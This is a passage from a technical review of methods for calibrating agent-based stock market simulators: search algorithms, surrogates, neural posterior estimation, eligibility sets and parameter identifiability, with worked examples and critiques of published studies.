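Bayesian optimisation uses the results of past trials to build a statistical model of the distance, whereas Nelder–Mead and genetic algorithms use them only to choose the next trials. This model, usually a Gaussian process, predicts the distance for every setting, including those not yet tried, with a margin of error. The program next simulates a setting where the distance could be low, either because the prediction is low or because the margin of error is wide. It then updates the statistical model and repeats.

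Bai, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Calibration of Multi-Agent Simulation Models from Output Series with Bayesian Optimization*, tested this on ABIDES, the simulated exchange described earlier. They chose "true" settings and used them to simulate 1,000 trading days, which served as the real data. For each candidate setting, they simulated 50 days and used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance to measure how far the distributions of minute-by-minute returns and volumes were from those in the real data. With two unknown parameters, the number of noise agents and the arrival rate of value agents, the search came close to the true values after 100 evaluations.

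Ordinary Bayesian optimisation converged more slowly with six and 18 parameters, so the researchers added a trust region, a box around the best setting so far that limits where the program looks next. The box grows after successes and shrinks after repeated failures. They ran the six-parameter search from 20 random starts with 100 evaluations each, and the 18-parameter search from 10 random starts with 300 evaluations each. The trust-region version did best in both cases and random search did worst. A search counted as successful when its distance was too small for a statistical test to reject the candidate, which is a weaker requirement than finding parameters close to the true ones.

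Bai and colleagues first tried to follow the slope of the distance downhill, as in training a neural network. A simulator provides no formula for the slope, so the program has to estimate it from extra runs. If it changes each of the 18 parameters in turn, one step takes 19 evaluations, and a limit of 300 evaluations allows only 15 steps. A variant that changes all the parameters at once needs fewer evaluations per step, but it also did badly. Bai and colleagues suspect the distance was too noisy and had too many local minima.

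A surrogate is a fast model that stands in for the simulator during the search, such as the Gaussian process. Gao and colleagues use XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, to fit the three parameters of their reduced Chiarella model. They spread 16,384 candidate settings evenly over the parameter space, simulate 2,000 of them and train XGBoost to predict the distance for a given setting. In each further round they simulate 300 more, the 200 with the lowest predicted distances and 100 chosen at random in case the predictions are wrong in some region. Fewer than five rounds are usually enough, so they simulate less than a quarter of the settings. For most stocks, the predicted distance at the best setting was within 10 per cent of the simulated one.

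Gao and colleagues compared their surrogate search with the likelihood-based method that Majewski and colleagues had used for the original model. The search achieved a distance about 10 per cent smaller on average for the stocks in New York and Hong Kong, and nearly the same distance in London. This is weaker evidence for the search than it appears, because the search minimises the distance used to compare the two methods and the older method does not. Nobody can check the estimates of κ, β and σ either, because the true values for real stocks are unknown.

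Habtemariam and Lee knew the true parameter values because they generated the data themselves. They used Brock and Hommes's market model, in which traders switch between forecasting rules according to recent profits. Each rule predicts that the price's next deviation from its fundamental value will be gx + b, where x is the current deviation, g measures trend following and b is a constant bias. They tried to recover g and b for two of the four rules. In the surrogate version of each search, a learning program ranks the 50 new candidates by predicted distance, and only the better half go to the simulator. This reduces the number of simulator evaluations from 2,500 to 1,275.

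Surrogates cut the computing time for this model by 36 to 39 per cent, but did not reliably improve the parameter estimates. The true values of g and b lay between −0.2 and 0.7. With the genetic algorithm, the average error was 0.48 without a surrogate, and two of the five surrogates raised it significantly, to 0.83 and 0.94. The best combination of methods had an average error of 0.23, 20 per cent lower than that of the best search without a surrogate. However, the errors in its five runs were 0.09, 0.11, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.09, so the ranking could easily change with new runs.

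The second-best combination used a surrogate that predicted the distance worse than a constant would. Habtemariam and Lee explain that the search needs only a rough ranking of the candidates, not accurate distances. Alternatively, the search may not have needed half of its candidates. Dropping 25 at random in each round would test this, but they did not include this among the 48 combinations they compared. In a second model, of economic growth, the surrogate led the particle swarm towards settings with more firms, which take longer to simulate, and this cancelled most of the time saving.

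All these surrogates predict how well the data will match, not how close the parameters are to the true ones. Jiang and colleagues compared four search methods on the Brock–Hommes model. In four of their five tests with two unknown parameters, the method that matched the data best also came closest to the true parameters. In the fifth, a particle swarm with a surrogate matched the series with a mean squared error of 0.49, against 1,560 for their own method, which estimates a posterior distribution. But the swarm's parameters were off by 0.18 on average, and their own method's by only 0.05. The true g in that test was 0.99, which makes deviations fade slowly, so a small parameter error probably builds up into a large price error.

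### Predicting the parameters with a neural network

The searches above usually start again for each new day of data. *Deep Calibration of Multi-Agent Model for Simulating Real-World Stock Trading* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a neural network to output the parameters directly from a day's mid-prices and order-book shapes. These parameters include the relative weight of fundamental value and past prices in traders' forecasts, their risk aversion and how far back they look.

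Training such a network is difficult because nobody knows the correct parameters for a real day. He and colleagues first ran 150 simulations with random parameters. They used the results to train a second neural network, the surrogate, to predict four features of the simulated market from the parameters, such as the thickness of the tails of returns and the distribution of order sizes. They then trained the main network to choose parameters for which the surrogate predicts the features of the real day. They needed the surrogate because it has a gradient that training can follow, and the simulator does not.

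They tested the method on 254 trading days of data on Chinese shares from 2020, using separate days for training and testing. It matched the shape of the order book about as well as ten rounds of Bayesian optimisation, and on more than 90 per cent of days the difference was below their threshold for an acceptable match. Random search also reached that threshold in ten rounds, so it was not hard to meet. The method's main advantage is that it can estimate the parameters for a new day without further simulation.

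He and colleagues also report that their network infers more trend following on days with a clear market trend. This is weak evidence about traders, because they trained the network to give similar parameters to days with similar market conditions. Trend following was almost unrelated to the market trend in the parameters found by ordinary search, and the correlation was only 0.17 even with the added training.

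| Method | How it proposes parameters | Cost in a published example |
|---|---|---|
| Nelder–Mead with threshold accepting | Replaces the worst of a few candidates and occasionally shifts them all | Usually one or two evaluations per step |
| Genetic algorithm | Mixes and alters the best candidates | 2,500 evaluations of 20 runs for four parameters (Habtemariam and Lee) |
| Genetic algorithm with surrogate | Does the same, but simulates only the more promising half | 1,275 evaluations of 20 runs for four parameters (Habtemariam and Lee) |
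| XGBoost surrogate | Picks from a fixed pool by predicted distance, and partly at random | Fewer than 3,500 evaluations for three parameters (Gao and colleagues) |
| Bayesian optimisation | Looks where the distance is probably low or still uncertain | 100 evaluations of 50 runs for six parameters, 300 for 18 (Bai and colleagues) |
| Neural network | Computes the parameters from the data | 150 runs for training, then none per day (He and colleagues) |

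The simulators differ, so the table gives only a rough idea of relative cost.

### Learning the distance from data

Whatever the search method, the modeller has to choose which features of the data the simulation should match. Bai and colleagues tried four standard ones in ABIDES: the autocorrelation of returns, their kurtosis, the clustering of large movements, and the relation between volume and the size of price changes. None varied regularly with the parameters. Using all four together narrowed down the candidates but left many local minima, and the researchers concluded that reducing the series to a few numbers loses too much information.

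Storchan, Vyetrenko and Balch (2021), in *Learning who is in the market from time series*, use a neural network to learn which features matter. They train a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into artificial series of returns and volumes. The discriminator scores how likely each real or generated series is to be real. Training improves both networks until the generated series are varied, have realistic statistics and are scored by the discriminator as likely to be real.

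The researchers then keep only the discriminator and apply it to the output of a market simulator. If D is its score and S(v) a series simulated with parameters v, they look for

v* = arg max (average of D(S(v)) over repeated runs).

The score replaces J, except that higher is better. The discriminator is trained without the market simulator, so the same discriminator can be used to calibrate any number of models of the same market.

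To test the method, Storchan and colleagues simulated a market with one market maker, 100 value agents and some noise agents. They treated the number of noise agents and the arrival rate of value agents as unknown. They picked two "true" settings, one for an ordinary liquid market and one for a "bumpy", illiquid market like that of the early Covid pandemic, and trained a discriminator on simulated series from each. They then scored every setting on a grid, with 20 runs per setting. In both cases the true setting scored highest, and nearby settings scored higher than distant ones.

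The test favoured the method because it had only two unknowns, the true setting was on the grid, and the "real" data came from the same simulator as the candidates. With data from an actual exchange, no setting would be exactly right, and the discriminator would have to rank series that are all unrealistic in some way. It has learned to spot the generator's faults, which may differ from the simulator's. If even the best score is low, researchers also cannot easily tell what is wrong, whereas the separate gaps in J show which statistics the model fails to reproduce.

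The researchers fix the types of trader in advance, and the search adjusts only how many there are and how often they trade, so the paper does not discover who is in the market, despite its title. If dealers had tacitly agreed to quote poor prices, this search would attribute the effect to the noise and value agents.

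## Estimating all the parameter values that fit

A search for the best fit returns one set of parameter values even when very different values fit almost as well. Jiang and colleagues tested four search methods on a market they had simulated with the Preis model, so they knew the true parameters. On average, the four methods matched the price series about equally well, with mean squared errors between 36,800 and 37,300. But their estimates were 0.30 to 1.09 away from the true parameters, on a scale where 1 is the full range of one parameter. Someone with only the price data could not have told which estimate was most accurate.

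The alternative is to estimate every combination of parameter values that is compatible with the data. Bayesian methods do this by estimating a posterior distribution, which shows how probable each combination is given the data, the model and prior assumptions. If only the product of two parameters affects prices, the posterior spreads along a curve of combinations with the same product, so researchers can see that they don't know either value separately.

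### Why the likelihood is hard to compute

By Bayes's rule, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood:

p(θ | x) ∝ p(θ) · p(x | θ).

Here θ stands for the parameters and x for the observed data. The prior p(θ) describes what the researcher assumes about θ before seeing the data, often that every value in a certain range is equally likely. The likelihood p(x | θ) is the probability (strictly, the probability density) that the model produces x when its parameters are θ.

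In the two-parameter model r(t+1) = βr(t) + noise, the likelihood is easy to compute if the noise is normally distributed, because each return then has a normal distribution with mean βr(t) and variance σ². The likelihood of an order-book model is harder to compute because most of the random events are hidden. In each step of Jiang and colleagues' version of the Preis model, each of 125 liquidity providers either sends an order or does not, which makes 2¹²⁵ (about 4 × 10³⁷) possible patterns, before counting order prices or the takers' actions. Many of these patterns lead to the same mid-price. Computing the likelihood would require adding up the probabilities of all the hidden histories that lead to the observed series, but the simulator only draws one history at a time.

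The Brock–Hommes model is an exception. Its likelihood has a formula because its traders follow fixed formulas and the only random event in each period is a normally distributed shock to the price. Zhang, Li and Tang (2026), in *Simulation-Efficient Double-Flow Neural Posterior Estimation for Agent-Based Models*, use this likelihood to compute a close approximation to the true posterior and test other methods against it. In one of their two settings, this reference posterior is narrow for the biases of two forecasting rules but broad for the same rules' trend coefficients. A wide range of trend-following strengths therefore fits the roughly 100 prices, and a better estimation method would not have narrowed it.

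### Approximate Bayesian computation

Approximate Bayesian computation replaces the likelihood with a comparison of simulated and real data. A program draws parameters from the prior, runs the simulator with them and computes summary statistics of the result. It keeps the draw only if these statistics are within a tolerance ε of the observed ones. After many repetitions, the kept draws approximate the posterior.

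Suppose the observed autocorrelation of 1,000 returns is 0.2, and under the prior β is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. With a tolerance of 0.1, the program keeps about 10 per cent of its draws, and the kept values of β have a standard deviation of about 0.066. The exact posterior's is 0.031, so the loose tolerance exaggerates the uncertainty. A tolerance of 0.02 reduces the standard deviation to 0.033, but the program then keeps only 2 per cent of its draws and needs about five times as many simulations to collect the same number of values.

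The waste grows quickly with the number of parameters. If a model had six parameters, each with its own statistic, and each statistic came close enough in 2 per cent of draws, the program would keep about one draw in 16 billion. More refined versions draw new parameter values near those that worked earlier, but Bai and colleagues still object to how much computing these need and to their ad hoc tuning.

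### Neural posterior estimation

Neural posterior estimation learns from every simulation, including those that look nothing like the real data. The researcher draws parameters θ₁, …, θ_N from the prior and simulates a series xᵢ from each θᵢ. A neural network q then learns to predict the parameters from the series. Its output is a whole probability distribution over θ, and training minimises

−(1/N) Σ log q(θᵢ | s(xᵢ)),

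where s(xᵢ) is a summary of the series. The network pays a large penalty whenever it gave a low probability to the parameters that actually produced a series. After training, the researcher enters the summary of the real data, and the network returns an estimate of the posterior.

Suppose that, among the simulated series that resemble the real one, half came from β = 0.1 and half from β = 0.3. A network that gives each value a probability of 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.69 on these series, while one that gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average penalty of 1.20. With enough simulations and a flexible enough network, the penalty is lowest when q equals the true posterior. A network trained to output a single number with the smallest squared error would output 0.2, a value that produced none of these series.

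Researchers usually build q as a normalising flow, which transforms a bell curve into the required shape through a series of reversible steps. Because the steps are reversible, the program can compute the probability density at any θ, which the training objective requires.

Researchers can reuse a trained network for another day or another share without running new simulations. If they care about only one data set, they can instead simulate in rounds, drawing each round's parameters from the latest estimate of the posterior. This concentrates the simulations on parameter values that are likely to fit the data, but the draws no longer come from the prior, so the training objective needs a correction.

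### Learned summary statistics

The summary s(x) can be a list of familiar statistics, such as variance and kurtosis, or the output of a second network, called an embedding network. Researchers train the embedding network to compress the series into a few numbers that help to predict the parameters. Zhang and colleagues' embedding network, for example, reads a Brock–Hommes price series in order and reduces it to eight numbers.

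Lopes Alves, Dyer and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network-Based Parameter Estimation of a Labour Market Agent-Based Model*, compared the two approaches on a simulation of workers who move between ten occupations. They estimated three parameters, once with ten standard statistics and once with a learned summary. The learned summary gave much narrower posteriors, with peaks near the true values. However, the researchers computed the standard statistics separately for each time step and pooled employment, unemployment, vacancies and labour demand across all occupations. Better-chosen statistics might have narrowed the gap.

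A learned summary can use patterns that nobody thought to measure, but researchers cannot easily tell what its numbers mean. It also keeps only what helps predict the parameters of the chosen model, so it may discard signs that the model is wrong.

### Results on market models

In 2023, Stillman and colleagues applied neural posterior estimation to real exchange data. To their knowledge, nobody had yet done this with a market simulator. They ran 10,000 simulations each of the zero-intelligence model and the extended Chiarella model, and set aside 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Their embedding network received either mid-prices and total volumes, or volume-weighted average prices at the top of the order book.

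On simulated data, the root-mean-square error for the four zero-intelligence parameters was 1.85 with mid-prices and volumes and 1.21 with average prices. For six Chiarella parameters, the errors were 0.77 and 0.82, respectively. Stillman and colleagues describe these results as highly accurate but do not say what scale the errors are on. If they used the logarithmic scale of their priors, always guessing the middle of each range would give an error below 1 for the zero-intelligence model, lower than both reported errors. The figures alone are therefore weak evidence that the method recovers parameters.

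In the zero-intelligence model, the posterior for μ, the rate of market orders, spread over the whole prior range, and with average prices it had two separate peaks. In the Chiarella model, the posteriors were narrow for the fundamentalists' strength κ and the noise σ, but often spanned the prior range for the trend followers' parameters. The results were similar for a day of real futures trading in Hong Kong, although one parameter of the fast trend followers was better determined there. Even with a method that uses the full series, one day of prices and volumes left much of the trend followers' behaviour undetermined.

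In January 2026, Jiang and colleagues combined the posterior with a search. They train a network on many simulations of a model (120,000 series for the Preis model), then use its posterior for a new data set to find promising regions of the parameter space. The program simulates candidates in several of these regions, keeps them apart so that they do not all converge on one spot, and retrains a local network in each region as results come in. This roughly halved the overall error in the parameters compared with three other search methods. It also matched the other methods' final results with 36 to 53 per cent of their simulations on average, not counting the initial training. For the Brock–Hommes model, that training took 19,200 simulations, whereas a search over two parameters was limited to 900. The method therefore saves computing time only for someone who calibrates the same simulator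 many times.

The results on the Preis model are less impressive than the halved error suggests. Across ten simulated markets, the average distance from the true parameters was 0.48 for the new method and between 0.90 and 0.96 for the other three. Ignoring the data and always choosing the middle of every parameter's range would have given an average distance of 0.70, and choosing at random about 0.97. The three older searches were therefore barely more accurate than random choice, although most of their fits to the prices were nearly as good as the new method's. The new method met the researchers' threshold for success in 92 of 100 runs, but choosing the middle of the ranges would also meet it in five of the ten markets.

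Jiang and colleagues' method uses a posterior but returns individual parameter settings, and they did not test whether the posterior has the right width. Zhang and colleagues compared whole posteriors for the Brock–Hommes model in a study published in October 2026. To save simulations, they train one network to generate artificial summaries from parameters, and train the posterior network on these and real simulations. With 1,000 simulations and 9,000 artificial summaries, the estimated posterior was closer on average to the reference than the one a standard network produced from 10,000 simulations. The run took 10 minutes instead of 65 in the first of two test cases, and 16 instead of 68 in the second. The accuracy gain is less certain than the time saving, because each case used only one simulated data set and the median result in the second was no better than the standard network's.

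### Eligibility sets

Bai and colleagues propose a method that needs no prior. Their eligibility set contains every parameter value that the data cannot reject:

E = {θ : d(simulated distribution under θ, observed distribution) ≤ η}.

For a single output, d is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions. The threshold η is set so that the true parameters pass with a chosen probability. For 95 per cent, η is about 1.36/√N when there are N independent observations and many more simulations, or 0.136 for N = 100. The set of values that pass is then a confidence region, which contains the true θ in at least about 95 per cent of cases. Unlike a posterior, it does not show which of the values inside it are more probable.

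In one example, customers arrive at a queue at rate λ = 0.5 and a server handles them at rate μ = 1. The observer sees only the average time customers spend in the system. In a long-running queue, the distribution of that time depends only on μ − λ, so λ = 0.2 and μ = 0.7 would look nearly the same. Of 1,000 candidate pairs, the ones that fit the data lay around the line μ − λ = 0.5. A search for the single best fit could have ended almost anywhere along that line.

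The researchers then tested the method on ABIDES with 17 configurations of the market, including the true one and four close to it. They simulated 100,000 half-hour sessions per configuration and used neural networks to reduce each session's 1,799 one-second returns to a set of features. A configuration passed only if every feature's distribution was close enough to the true one, with a higher threshold to allow for testing many features at once. The true configuration passed with all five ways of extracting features that they tried. Three of these rejected every wrong configuration, and the other two each accepted one that was close to the true configuration. Rules that compared only the features' averages did worse, sometimes rejecting the true configuration or accepting many wrong ones. In further tests with one to five unknown parameters and 20 candidates each, the true values always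 passed.

The task was easy because there was so much data. A real market has one session from 9:30 to 10:00 per trading day, so collecting 100,000 would take almost 400 years. With one year's 250 sessions, the threshold for one feature would be 20 times as high, and many more wrong configurations would pass.

Testing 20 candidates also covers little of a five-parameter space. Bai and colleagues suggest computing only the highest and lowest values that a quantity of interest, such as the volatility expected under a new trading rule, takes within the set of eligible settings. They prove that these bounds hold with the same confidence as the set itself, but leave the computation to later work. The bounds could be enough for a regulator, because a forecast may be nearly the same for all eligible settings even when the parameter values differ considerably.

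### Checking the estimates

The simplest check is to simulate data with known parameters and see whether the method recovers them. A single success is weak evidence, because it could be luck, and the distance between the estimate and the true value does not show whether the stated uncertainty is right.

A coverage check tests whether the estimated uncertainty is accurate. Researchers draw many parameter values from the prior, simulate a market with each and compute a posterior from each simulated market. They then take a 90 per cent credible interval from each posterior, which is a range that holds 90 per cent of the posterior probability. About 90 per cent of these intervals should contain the true value, the one used in the simulation. Simulation-based calibration is a finer version of this check. It counts how many of, say, 999 draws from each posterior lie below the true value. If the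 posteriors are correct, every count from 0 to 999 is equally likely. If too many counts lie near both ends, the posteriors are too narrow.

Zhang, Li and Tang (2026), in *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models*, ran both versions on the Franke–Westerhoff model, in which traders switch between trading on fundamental value and following price changes. Its likelihood has no usable formula. They simulated 100 markets with 98 returns each and estimated three parameters. For networks trained from scratch, the 90 per cent intervals contained the true value in 86, 92 and 90 per cent of cases, close to the target given a standard error of about three percentage points. (These figures leave out five markets for which the procedure did not finish.)

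Intervals can have good coverage even when the data are uninformative. One of the three parameters sets how strongly traders move to the strategy that has earned more. Its 90 per cent intervals spanned 89 per cent of the prior range on average. Intervals based on the prior alone would span 90 per cent, so the returns added almost no information about this parameter. A network that always output the prior, whatever the data, would pass the coverage check perfectly, so researchers need to report the width of the intervals too.

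In a posterior predictive check, researchers draw parameters from the posterior, simulate new data and compare them with the real data. Stillman and colleagues did something similar for their day of Hong Kong market data, using market features they had not used in training. The calibrated Chiarella model reproduced the heavy tails of returns and the link between volume and volatility. But the skewness of returns was −0.95 in the simulation and 0.44 in the real data, and large price movements clustered less in the simulation. A parameter describing the distribution of volumes in the order book was 0.28 in the simulation and below 0.02 in the real data. The model had therefore left out or distorted something about that market, even though some of its posteriors were narrow.

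A posterior can pass a predictive check and still be inaccurate. In one Brock–Hommes setting, Zhang and colleagues found that simulations from the standard network's posterior came closest to the observed price path, but that posterior was on average further from the reference posterior than those from all five versions of their own method.

### Narrow posteriors from a wrong model

Recovery and coverage checks use data simulated from the model itself, so they cannot detect misspecification, where no parameter values make the model describe the real process. The posterior of a misspecified model concentrates on the values that come closest to the data and narrows as data accumulate, just as it would for a correct model.

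Suppose a market has no trend followers, but brokers complete part of each large order one period late. A purchase then raises the price in two successive periods, which can give returns an autocorrelation of 0.2. A researcher who fits r(t+1) = βr(t) + noise would estimate that β is between 0.14 and 0.26 from 1,000 returns, and between 0.194 and 0.206 from 100,000. If she interprets β as the strength of trend following, both ranges are wrong because the true strength is zero, and the larger sample only narrows the range around the wrong value.

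A predictive check could expose the error, because the fitted model implies a correlation of β² = 0.04 between returns two periods apart, whereas the late orders produce none. With 1,000 returns, the standard error is about 0.03, so the researcher would often miss the difference. With 100,000 returns, the difference would be obvious, but only if the researcher looked at that correlation.

A neural network also has to extrapolate if the real data look unlike anything in its training simulations, and its answer may then be far from even the misspecified model's own posterior. Researchers can partly guard against this by checking whether the summary of the real data lies among the simulated summaries. In the Franke–Westerhoff tests, Zhang and colleagues also took a network trained on a market where traders switched strategies less readily and applied it unchanged to the new markets. The network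 tended to overestimate the noise in the trend followers' demand, and its 90 per cent intervals for that parameter contained the true value in only 83 per cent of the cases that finished. The change of market may not be the only cause, because the researchers had trained the network around a single data set.

The posterior also gives no probability to strategies that the model leaves out. It divides a total probability of one among the model's settings, however badly they all fit. An eligibility set can come out empty if there are enough data and the features capture the mismatch, which would show that none of the candidates is right. But Bai and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the model can reproduce the truth, and a set that is not empty may still contain only wrong answers.

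## Checking whether the strategy parameters are identified

Even a correct model can have parameters that prices do not determine. Sometimes no price record, however long, can distinguish two parameter values, as with the order rates in the opening section. In other cases a long enough record could, but the one a researcher has may be far too short.

### Two examples worked by hand

For exact non-identification, take the model r(t+1) = βr(t) + noise again, and suppose β is the share of traders who follow trends multiplied by the strength of their reaction. If 20 per cent of traders react with strength 1.0, β is 0.2. If 40 per cent react with strength 0.5, β is also 0.2. Given the same random shocks, the two markets produce the same prices to the last digit, so a better distance or search method cannot help. (An outsider who sees two firms charge 6 but does not know their costs has the same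 problem.)

Whether this matters depends on what the researcher wants to predict. A rule that drives out half the trend followers lowers β to 0.1 in both markets, so she can predict its effect without knowing which market she is in. But a rule that caps the strength of each trader's reaction at 0.6 lowers β to 0.12 in the first market and leaves it at 0.2 in the second.

As an example of weak identification, suppose that N traders each buy or sell s units at random every minute, and that each unit of net buying moves the price by φ. The variance of returns is then φ²Ns², which is 400φ² both for 100 traders with orders of 2 units and for 400 traders with orders of 1 unit. The two distributions still differ slightly, because the excess kurtosis of returns is −2/N, or −0.02 for 100 traders and −0.005 for 400. With 2,300 returns, about a week of one-minute prices, the standard error of the kurtosis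 is roughly √(24/2,300), or 0.10, which is far larger than the difference of 0.015. The researcher would need about 427,000 returns for the difference to equal two standard errors. That is more than three years of trading, during which N and s would have to stay the same.

Traded volume separates the two markets at once, because the traders buy and sell 200 units a minute in the first and 400 in the second. (If the price record were exact, the smallest price step would also reveal s. The example assumes that other small disturbances blur the steps.)

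Statisticians call these two properties structural and practical identifiability. Parameters are structurally identifiable if ideal data would reveal them, and practically identifiable if finite, noisy data do (Borile, Lenti and colleagues, 2025, *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model*). When different parameters, or different models, lead to the same output, agent-based modellers call it "equifinality". Researchers can seldom derive the price distribution of an order-book model analytically, so they have to test identification numerically. *On parameter identifiability problem in Agent Based economical models* (Di Molfetta, 2016) discusses the limits of such tests.

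### The number of high-frequency traders

Platt and Gebbie first encountered the problem with a model by Jacob Leal and colleagues, who had used it to study how the number of fast traders affects flash crashes. The model's slow traders switch between following trends and trading on fundamental value. Its fast traders act only after a large enough price change, and they size their orders to absorb what the slow traders have left in the book. Platt and Gebbie wanted to use the model to measure how far high-frequency trading had spread in South Africa, where minimum transaction costs had made it largely unprofitable until late 2013.

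With its published settings, the model passed the usual test of realism, because its returns had fat tails and large movements clustered. In *The Problem of Calibrating an Agent-Based Model of High-Frequency Trading*, Platt and Gebbie then used five statistics to fit ten of its parameters to a week of Anglo American prices. They ran Nelder–Mead 20 times and a genetic algorithm 10 times, starting each search with between 100 and 10,000 fast traders.

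The average number of fast traders estimated over 20 Nelder–Mead runs had a 95 per cent interval of 3,611 to 7,746. Estimates from single runs varied far more, with a standard deviation of about 4,400, calculated from the published standard error. Numbers drawn at random from the starting range would have a standard deviation of about 2,900. The researchers therefore learned almost nothing about how many fast traders there were by fitting the model to the prices.

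Because five statistics may be too few to determine ten parameters, Platt and Gebbie repeated the Nelder–Mead runs with only four free parameters. The number of fast traders still varied widely. The best of these fits had 7,299 fast traders and 1,005 slow ones, a ratio of about seven to one. The best Nelder–Mead fit with ten parameters had 5,150 fast traders and 9,783 slow ones, so slow traders were the majority by nearly two to one.

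Only one parameter seemed to converge, the upward drift in the prices at which traders place orders. Bad values of the drift raised the distance J above 20 million, while the worst combinations of the poorly determined parameters raised it to 5,000 at most. The drift is easy to estimate because large values make prices rise implausibly fast, which has little to do with strategy. If nothing offset it, a drift of 0.1 per cent a minute would multiply the price about tenfold in 2,300 minutes, and real prices almost never rise that much in a week. Even so, the estimates from different runs were close only relative to the starting range of 0 to 10 per cent a minute. The interval for their average was 0.04 to 0.21 per cent, and the drift in the best fit was 0.004 per cent.

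### Twenty fits of the Preis model

The failure might have been specific to that model, whose slow traders set order prices without looking at the order book. Platt and Gebbie therefore turned to the Preis model, whose liquidity providers do look at it. They again ran Nelder–Mead 20 times, with the same five statistics and the same week's 2,300 one-minute prices. As the opening section described, the runs produced similar fits but different parameters. The table shows how much the parameters differed. Its last two columns are calculated from the published standard errors and starting ranges.

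| Parameter | Starting range | 95% interval for the average of 20 runs | Standard deviation between runs | Standard deviation of random draws from the starting range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit-order rate α | 0.1–0.5 | 0.155–0.252 | 0.104 | 0.115 |
| Market-order rate μ | 0–0.1 | 0.069–0.101 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Cancellation rate δ | 0–0.1 | 0.055–0.078 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Drift in takers' leaning ΔS | 0–0.1 | 0.027–0.057 | 0.032 | 0.029 |
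| Base order depth λ₀ | 0–200 | 137–191 | 57 | 58 |
| Providers' retreat C | 0–20 | 11.1–21.3 | 10.9 | 5.8 |

The spread between runs is more informative than the intervals, which look fairly narrow but would shrink further with every added run even if the runs kept disagreeing. For five of the parameters, the spread is about the same as for random draws, and for C it is nearly twice as large because Nelder–Mead can leave its starting range. The prices did have some influence on the result. For example, the average λ₀ moved from 100, the middle of its range, to 164. But a researcher who ran the search only once would have reported something close to a random number.

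Platt and Gebbie then computed J for 1,000 combinations of two parameters at a time. For α, μ, δ and ΔS, J was mostly flat but rose steeply where the order book runs empty, for instance where traders cancel many orders and market orders arrive nearly as often as limit orders. For λ₀ and C, J had a clear minimum. This is consistent with the close agreement, mentioned earlier, between the eight genetic algorithm runs that refitted only these two parameters, which gave intervals of 193 to 197 for the average λ₀ and 18.7 to 19.4 for the average C.

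This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers fixed the other four parameters, even though the earlier search could not determine their values. Both estimates also lie close to the upper limits of their search ranges, 200 and 20, so the runs may have agreed partly because of those limits. However, the plot of J does show a minimum in the same region.

### Why the fits disagreed

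Platt and Gebbie's preferred explanation is the matching of orders. Order prices determine the best offers and therefore the mid-price, whereas submission and cancellation rates affect it only through the state of the book. Many combinations of these rates lead to similar price movements. In support, they point out that researchers have had more success with models of daily prices, which use a formula to compute the price from traders' demands instead of matching orders.

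They also acknowledge faults in their own method. Computing the weights W requires inverting a nearly singular matrix, which can amplify small errors. The resulting W gives heavy weight to the mean and standard deviation of the log price and almost none to kurtosis. Computing time limited them to five simulations per candidate. They argue that a faulty W should have made J erratic for every parameter, but J was smooth for λ₀ and C.

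That deals with the numerical problem but not with the choice of statistics. The mean log price over one week depends largely on the price's random movements and gives little information about how often traders send orders. Searching for a single best fit may also be part of the problem. Platt (2019), in *A Comparison of Economic Agent-Based Model Calibration Methods*, found that Bayesian estimation consistently did better than minimising a distance, though he concluded that no existing technique could definitively calibrate large models.

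Misspecification cannot be the whole explanation either. Jiang and colleagues tested four search methods on data generated by the Preis model itself, and three of them still recovered its parameters hardly better than random guessing. Other order-book models have the same difficulty. *A simple learning agent interacting with an agent-based market model* expects local minima in its distance function and describes its calibrated parameters as indicative rather than robust.

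### Comparing whole distributions of one-second prices

Like Bai and colleagues, Yang and colleagues attribute the problem to the information that summary statistics discard. They propose using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between simulated and observed prices instead. Using one-second prices from the Preis model, they mapped this distance over 10,000 combinations of λ₀ and C. The best-fitting region was considerably smaller than the one they got with four moments. With 30-minute prices, the 2,000 best combinations all fitted about equally well. However, one-second prices provide 1,800 times as many observations over the same period, so sample size could account for much of the difference between the one-second and 30-minute results.

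Yang and colleagues then fitted all six parameters to ten simulated hours. Searches that minimised the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance reached a smaller distance than searches that minimised the gap between the four moments in all ten cases, and a smaller moment gap in nine. A search that works properly should do at least as well as any other on the measure it minimises, so the moment-based searches must have stopped well short of their best fit. The experiment therefore shows that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance guides a search better than these four moments do, but not that it identifies the parameters, because they report how well the prices match and not how close the fitted parameters are to the true ones.

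The new distance makes other parts of the search harder, because good combinations of α and μ, and of δ and ΔS, are scattered across the search space. The researchers used an algorithm that runs ten searches at once and rewards them for staying apart. On simulated data it reached an average distance of 0.0309, about 16 per cent lower than a version of Bayesian optimisation and 36 per cent lower than approximate Bayesian computation. On an hour of real prices of a US stock index it reached 0.0487, which was only about 6 and 17 per cent lower. All three methods minimised the same distance, so these gains come from the search algorithm.

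For simulated data, Yang and colleagues treat a distance below 0.0320 as statistically indistinguishable from a perfect match. The distance for real prices is above that threshold. The threshold also assumes independent observations, but each one-second price is nearly the same as the last. Two runs of the correct model with different random numbers could easily be more than 0.0320 apart, and a search through 10,000 candidates may find a wrong one whose random path happens to match.

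The distance also ignores the order in which prices occur, so shuffling an hour of prices would not change it. In the two-parameter model with normally distributed noise, the settings β = 0, σ² = 1 and β = 0.2, σ² = 0.96, which the variance alone could not separate, also give returns the same normal distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the two markets' returns therefore approaches zero as the record grows, although only the second market has trend followers. The two markets can be told apart by their autocorrelation with a few hundred returns. Comparing whole distributions thus preserves some information that moments lose, but it misses the dependence between successive returns, which a well-chosen moment can measure.

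### Calibrating to several series at once

*Alleviating Non-identifiability* (Wang, Ren and Yang, 2024) works out how much it helps to fit a model to other market series as well as prices. It defines the non-identifiable set as all parameter values for which the model's output differs from the data by less than a tolerance ε, and measures non-identifiability as the share of the parameter space that this set occupies. With several series, a parameter value stays in the set only if it fits every one of them. For example, if 20 per cent of the parameter space fits the mid-price, half of that also fits the traded volume, and half of what remains also fits the gap between the best buying and selling prices, 5 per cent is left.

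To search for such values, they minimise the largest of the separate distances:

F = max(D₁, D₂, …, D_K),

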